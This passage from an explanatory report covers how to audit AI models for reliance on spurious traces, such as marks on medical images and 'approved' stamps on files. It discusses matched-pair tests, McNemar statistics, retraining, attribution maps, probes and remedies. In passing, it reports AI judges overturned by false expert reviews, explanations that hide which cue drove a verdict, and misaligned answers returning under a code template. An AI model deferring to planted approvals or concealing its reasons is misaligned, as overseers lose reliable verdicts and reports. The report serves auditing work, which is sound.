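The researchers found drawn marks or overlays on 4,970 of 13,940 images. In 856 questions, an arrow, circle or similar mark pointed to the relevant finding, although the task didn't require the mark. The researchers tried to erase the marks from 370 of these questions and kept the 200 where the edit succeeded. Models answered the original and edited versions ten times each, and GPT-5.4 judged whether their explanations for the original mentioned or relied on the mark.

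| Model family | Explanations that used the mark | Average change in accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 40.7% | −1.82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | −1.18 points |
| Qwen3-VL | 36.6% | −0.83 points |
| MedGemma | 41.4% | +0.23 points |

The MedGemma models cited the marks most often but lost no accuracy without them. GPT-5.4 mini lost 3.55 points, and the full GPT-5.4 lost 0.05. The largest drop highlighted in the paper, 3.75 points for one Qwen3.5 model, is a net change of only seven or eight questions out of 200. These models therefore depended on the marks much less than one might expect from the number of marked images.

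Other marks were harder to remove. Text inside the image gave away or strongly suggested the answer in 65 questions, but the researchers judged only 15 of these safe to edit. They also confirmed that a device or other treatment material, such as an implant, was a shortcut in nine questions. Erasing it would have changed the image's medical content, so they recommend leaving such questions out.

#### Whether the edits did other damage

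To limit damage, the researchers gave the image editor a small crop, let it change only the pixels under a mask, and pasted the result back into the original picture. They generated five versions of each edit, and a model rejected any that left part of the mark, altered the anatomy or added something new.

Medical experts then reviewed samples of the edits. They judged 45 of 46 image edits and 142 of 150 text repairs valid, and had minor concerns about the rest. They also thought 148 of the text repairs had weakened the cue at least partly. This is good evidence that most edits were sound, but the image results apply only to marks that the software could erase cleanly.

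The researchers also used filtering and repairs to build a set of 1,000 questions, called MedQA-MM. On these, models were right 5.21% of the time without the image and 12.33% with the options alone. Both figures are well below chance, probably because the selection favoured questions that models get wrong without the image. With the image, question and options, models were right 26.59% of the time, slightly less than with the image and options alone (28.47%). Experts examined 70 errors and attributed 29 to faults in the question or the data. Wang and colleagues describe the set as "shortcut-mitigated", which allows that some shortcuts remain.

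If other traces carry the same information, removing one can also make a model look less dependent on traces than it is. This may have happened with the employment tribunal classifier.

### Adding the trace to clean records

In an office's files, a stamp usually appears alongside other signs of approval. A tester can add stamps to randomly chosen unstamped files, so that the stamp is unrelated to their contents. The tester can also stamp a file known to be faulty, which directly tests whether a false approval would mislead the model.

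Suppose a tester takes 400 unstamped files and makes a copy of each with an "approved" stamp. The model judges both versions. In 36 pairs the stamp turns a fail into a pass, in 8 it turns a pass into a fail, and in the other 356 the verdict stays the same. The net shift towards passing is

(36 − 8) / 400 = 7 percentage points

If the stamp had no effect, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, so we would expect about 22 in each direction. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. With b changes in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is

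(b − c)² / (b + c) = (36 − 8)² / (36 + 8) ≈ 17.8

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 17.8 or higher about once in 40,000 tests. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 16.6. The 95% confidence interval for the net shift runs from about 4 to 10 points. The calculation assumes that the 400 files are separate cases, not, say, many copies of one letter.

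McNemar's test can miss an effect that changes verdicts in both directions. If 22 verdicts had changed each way, the statistic would be zero even if the stamp had caused every change. The tester should therefore also run the model twice on the unstamped files to measure ordinary variation. If those two runs disagree on 10 files, the stamp changed about 34 more verdicts than ordinary variation would.

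A statistically significant effect can still be too small to matter. In their tests of AI judges, Lukassen and colleagues also required a minimum effect size, because almost every result would have counted as a bias on significance alone. The number of biases found depends on that minimum. The median judge from 2026 was biased in six of the twelve tests with a minimum of 2 extra changed verdicts per 100, and in three with a minimum of 10.

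The experiments by Brown and colleagues suggest further controls. The researchers ran each judge three times with the false expert review and three times without it, then compared the majority verdicts. They also found that a note naming a source but asserting nothing had about the same effect as a meaningless note of the same length. In the stamp test, a third copy with a plain date stamp would similarly show whether any new mark changes verdicts.

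A trace's effect also depends on where it appears and whether it is favourable. The false review had about half as much effect partway through the agent's record as in the judge's instructions. On four of the five datasets, a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim of success. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, example verdicts in a prompt had the opposite pattern, with only a majority of acceptances changing the judge's behaviour. It is therefore worth testing both "approved" and "refused" stamps where they would normally appear.

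### Retraining without the trace

A developer can edit records to test what a finished model responds to. To find out whether a trace in the training data caused the response, the developer can train a second model the same way on data without the trace. Murray and colleagues used this method to confirm where Tülu 3 had learned to reject true premises.

A developer can also vary how common the trace is. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) added an artificial microscope-lens mark to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images in a skin-image dataset and trained ten networks on the resulting datasets. The more melanomas had the mark, the more the network relied on it. A steady relationship like this is stronger evidence than a single comparison, because two training runs can differ by chance. With either method, the developer has to compare the models on records where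 the trace no longer predicts the label.

Retraining is the strongest of these tests, but it takes a lot of compute. It also doesn't replace the stamp test, because a language model can rely on a stamp even if it wasn't trained on that office's files.

### What an alignment audit should measure

Overall accuracy is a poor measure for an alignment audit. Suppose an independent review of the 400 files finds violations in 100 of them. Without the stamp, the model misses 20 violations and wrongly fails 45 of the 300 sound files. The stamp changes 36 files from fail to pass, 24 of which contain violations, and 8 from pass to fail, 3 of which contain violations. With the stamp, the model therefore misses 41 violations and wrongly fails 38 sound files. The number of missed violations more than doubles, but accuracy drops only from about 84% to 80%.

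An audit should compare at least four outcomes with the trace present and absent:

- Missed violations are the share of known violations that the model passes. In the example, this rises from 20% to 41%. The audit needs enough files with violations to measure it, and someone has to identify them without relying on the original approval.
- Deference to earlier approval is the share of correct "fail" verdicts that a false approval overturns, here 24 of 80, or 30%. The audit should also count the wrong verdicts that a true approval corrects. For the judge that Brown and colleagues studied most closely, only about a third of such corrections came from better investigation.
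- Unacknowledged reliance is the share of changed verdicts whose explanation doesn't mention the trace. Marioriyad and colleagues counted mentions across all explanations, but an audit should look specifically at the verdicts that changed. A trace can also affect an explanation without changing the verdict, and *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a way to measure this for misleading labels.
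- Some misconduct may appear only in one format, as when a Python template brought back misaligned answers. The audit should ask the same questions in plain language, in the office's form and in an unrelated form of similar length, then compare how often the model deceives or gives harmful advice in each.

Tests for demographic bias won't cover these outcomes. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) swapped details that should not have affected decisions in ten high-stakes fields. Authority cues changed 5.8% of decisions, while demographic cues changed 2.2%.

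### Attribution maps

Attribution maps, such as the heatmaps that exposed the copyright tag on horse pictures, can reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought to test for. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019), for example, used them to show that a skin cancer model relied on the dark corners of some photographs. But the study cautions that a map centred on the mole doesn't prove that the model used the mole's medically meaningful features.

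A map shows a location, which can contain several features. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) compared classifiers for big noses and pointy noses, and the maps for both highlighted the nose. Similarly, a highlighted stamp could mean that the model used the word "approved" or only the red ink. Editing the word and the colour separately would distinguish the two.

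Maps can also miss a shortcut completely. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier learned to recognise sheep by a patch the researchers had added to the training pictures. When it misclassified a picture without the patch, the map couldn't highlight the missing patch. The researchers found the cause only by tracing the prediction back to the training images. An office would face the same problem if a model rejected a valid file because it lacked the usual stamp.

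Averaging maps over many files assumes that a shortcut affects the same part of every image, as *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes. Official stamps can be anywhere on a page, so an average could blur them into the background. The study instead groups images with similar maps.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes a study in which people used these maps to assess models. The results suggest that people may not make reliable decisions even when the method can reveal a spurious signal. Maps are therefore most useful for choosing which marks to test with matched pairs.

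### Internal probes

Probes, like those researchers attached to MedCLIP, show what information a model's internal activity contains but not whether the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, makes the same point.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that receives three numbers and has three internal units. The first unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third holds the last number. The output weights on these units are 0, 1 and 0, so the output equals the second unit. A probe can read the first and third units perfectly, but neither affects the output.

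Rane and colleagues found the same problem in realistic networks. They took the skin cancer network that had never trained on the microscope mark and tested it on pictures where the mark was increasingly common among melanomas. The network couldn't have learned to rely on the mark, yet the probe gave the mark up to 12% of the total importance among the features tested. Early layers represent any mark visible in the picture, and this network filtered it out in later layers. The researchers developed a method that accounts for all the listed features together, and it gave the mark less than 1% in the last two layers. The method also estimates how much of the network's activity the listed features don't explain, which can help an auditor notice that something is missing from the list.

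Changing a model's internal activity is a better test of whether it depends on a trace than reading that activity. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer factual questions falsely. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed about 1%.

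Even this kind of test can miss dependence. A model may store the same information twice, and *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) shows that an intervention can fail if the probe reads one copy and the model uses the other. If changing the internal activity has no effect but adding a stamp to the page changes the verdicts, the auditor should trust the stamp test.

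### Comparing the remedies

If a model depends on a trace that it shouldn't use, the developer can change the records in several ways:

| Remedy | What it loses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every record with the trace | Whole cases, often of one kind | The remaining records no longer represent the office's work |
| Mask or erase the trace | Any legitimate information in it | Another mark reveals the same thing, or the edit leaves a trace |
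| Balance the data so that the trace no longer predicts the label | The real association, which may be useful for some tasks | It works only for known traces, and artificial records may be recognisable |
| Keep the trace and its provenance for auditors but hide them from the model | The same information for the model, and some effort to maintain two versions | Someone gives the model the full version by mistake |

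Deleting the files that contain a trace is the simplest remedy but can be the most damaging. The benefit office puts its appeal paragraph only into refusals, so deleting every letter that contains it would leave no refusals to learn from. Masking the paragraph would keep the medical evidence in those files.

Balancing the data can mean repeating rare combinations, such as approved files without a stamp, or creating new examples of them. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) compared the two for a model that detected fluid around the lungs partly from the direction of the X-ray beam. Under the strongest bias, its measure of reliance on this shortcut was 0.593 with no correction. Adding generated versions of the X-rays to the training data lowered it to 0.115, near the level for unbiased data. Neither repeating rare examples nor making ordinary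 changes such as cropping and rotation lowered it that far.

When a model provides a second check on people's decisions, it is usually best to hide the stamp from the model but keep it for auditors, who can then restore it to run a matched-pair test. Wang and colleagues likewise recommend that anyone releasing a repaired dataset keep its provenance, the list of suspected cues and the status of each repair. The entries for individual marks described in the previous section would provide most of this information for office files.

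#### How an edit creates a new trace

Developers often erase a mark by inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible content. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) shows that common inpainting software also subtly changes the rest of the picture, because it compresses and reconstructs the whole image. Two commercial detectors correctly classified over 90% of real and inpainted images. When the researchers restored the original pixels everywhere outside the edited area, accuracy fell to about 55%, even though the generated content was still there.

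Suppose a developer uses such software to erase the stamps from approved files and leaves the other files alone. Every approved file now has slight changes from the reconstruction, and a model could learn to approve files that have them. The same problem arises with text if a language model rewrites only the refusal letters, since its style could reveal which letters are refusals.

Pasting the edited area back into the original page, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids most of the changes outside that area. The area itself may still look different, so the developer should make a similar edit to a blank part of each unstamped file. The developer can also repeat the edits with a second tool. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removed objects from pictures, then repeated all 1,306 edits with a different kind of software and found that its main results held. Another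 check is to fit a new trace-only baseline whose only inputs are whether and how someone edited each file. If it predicts the label better than guessing, the editing history has become a trace, and the developer should check whether the model can detect it.
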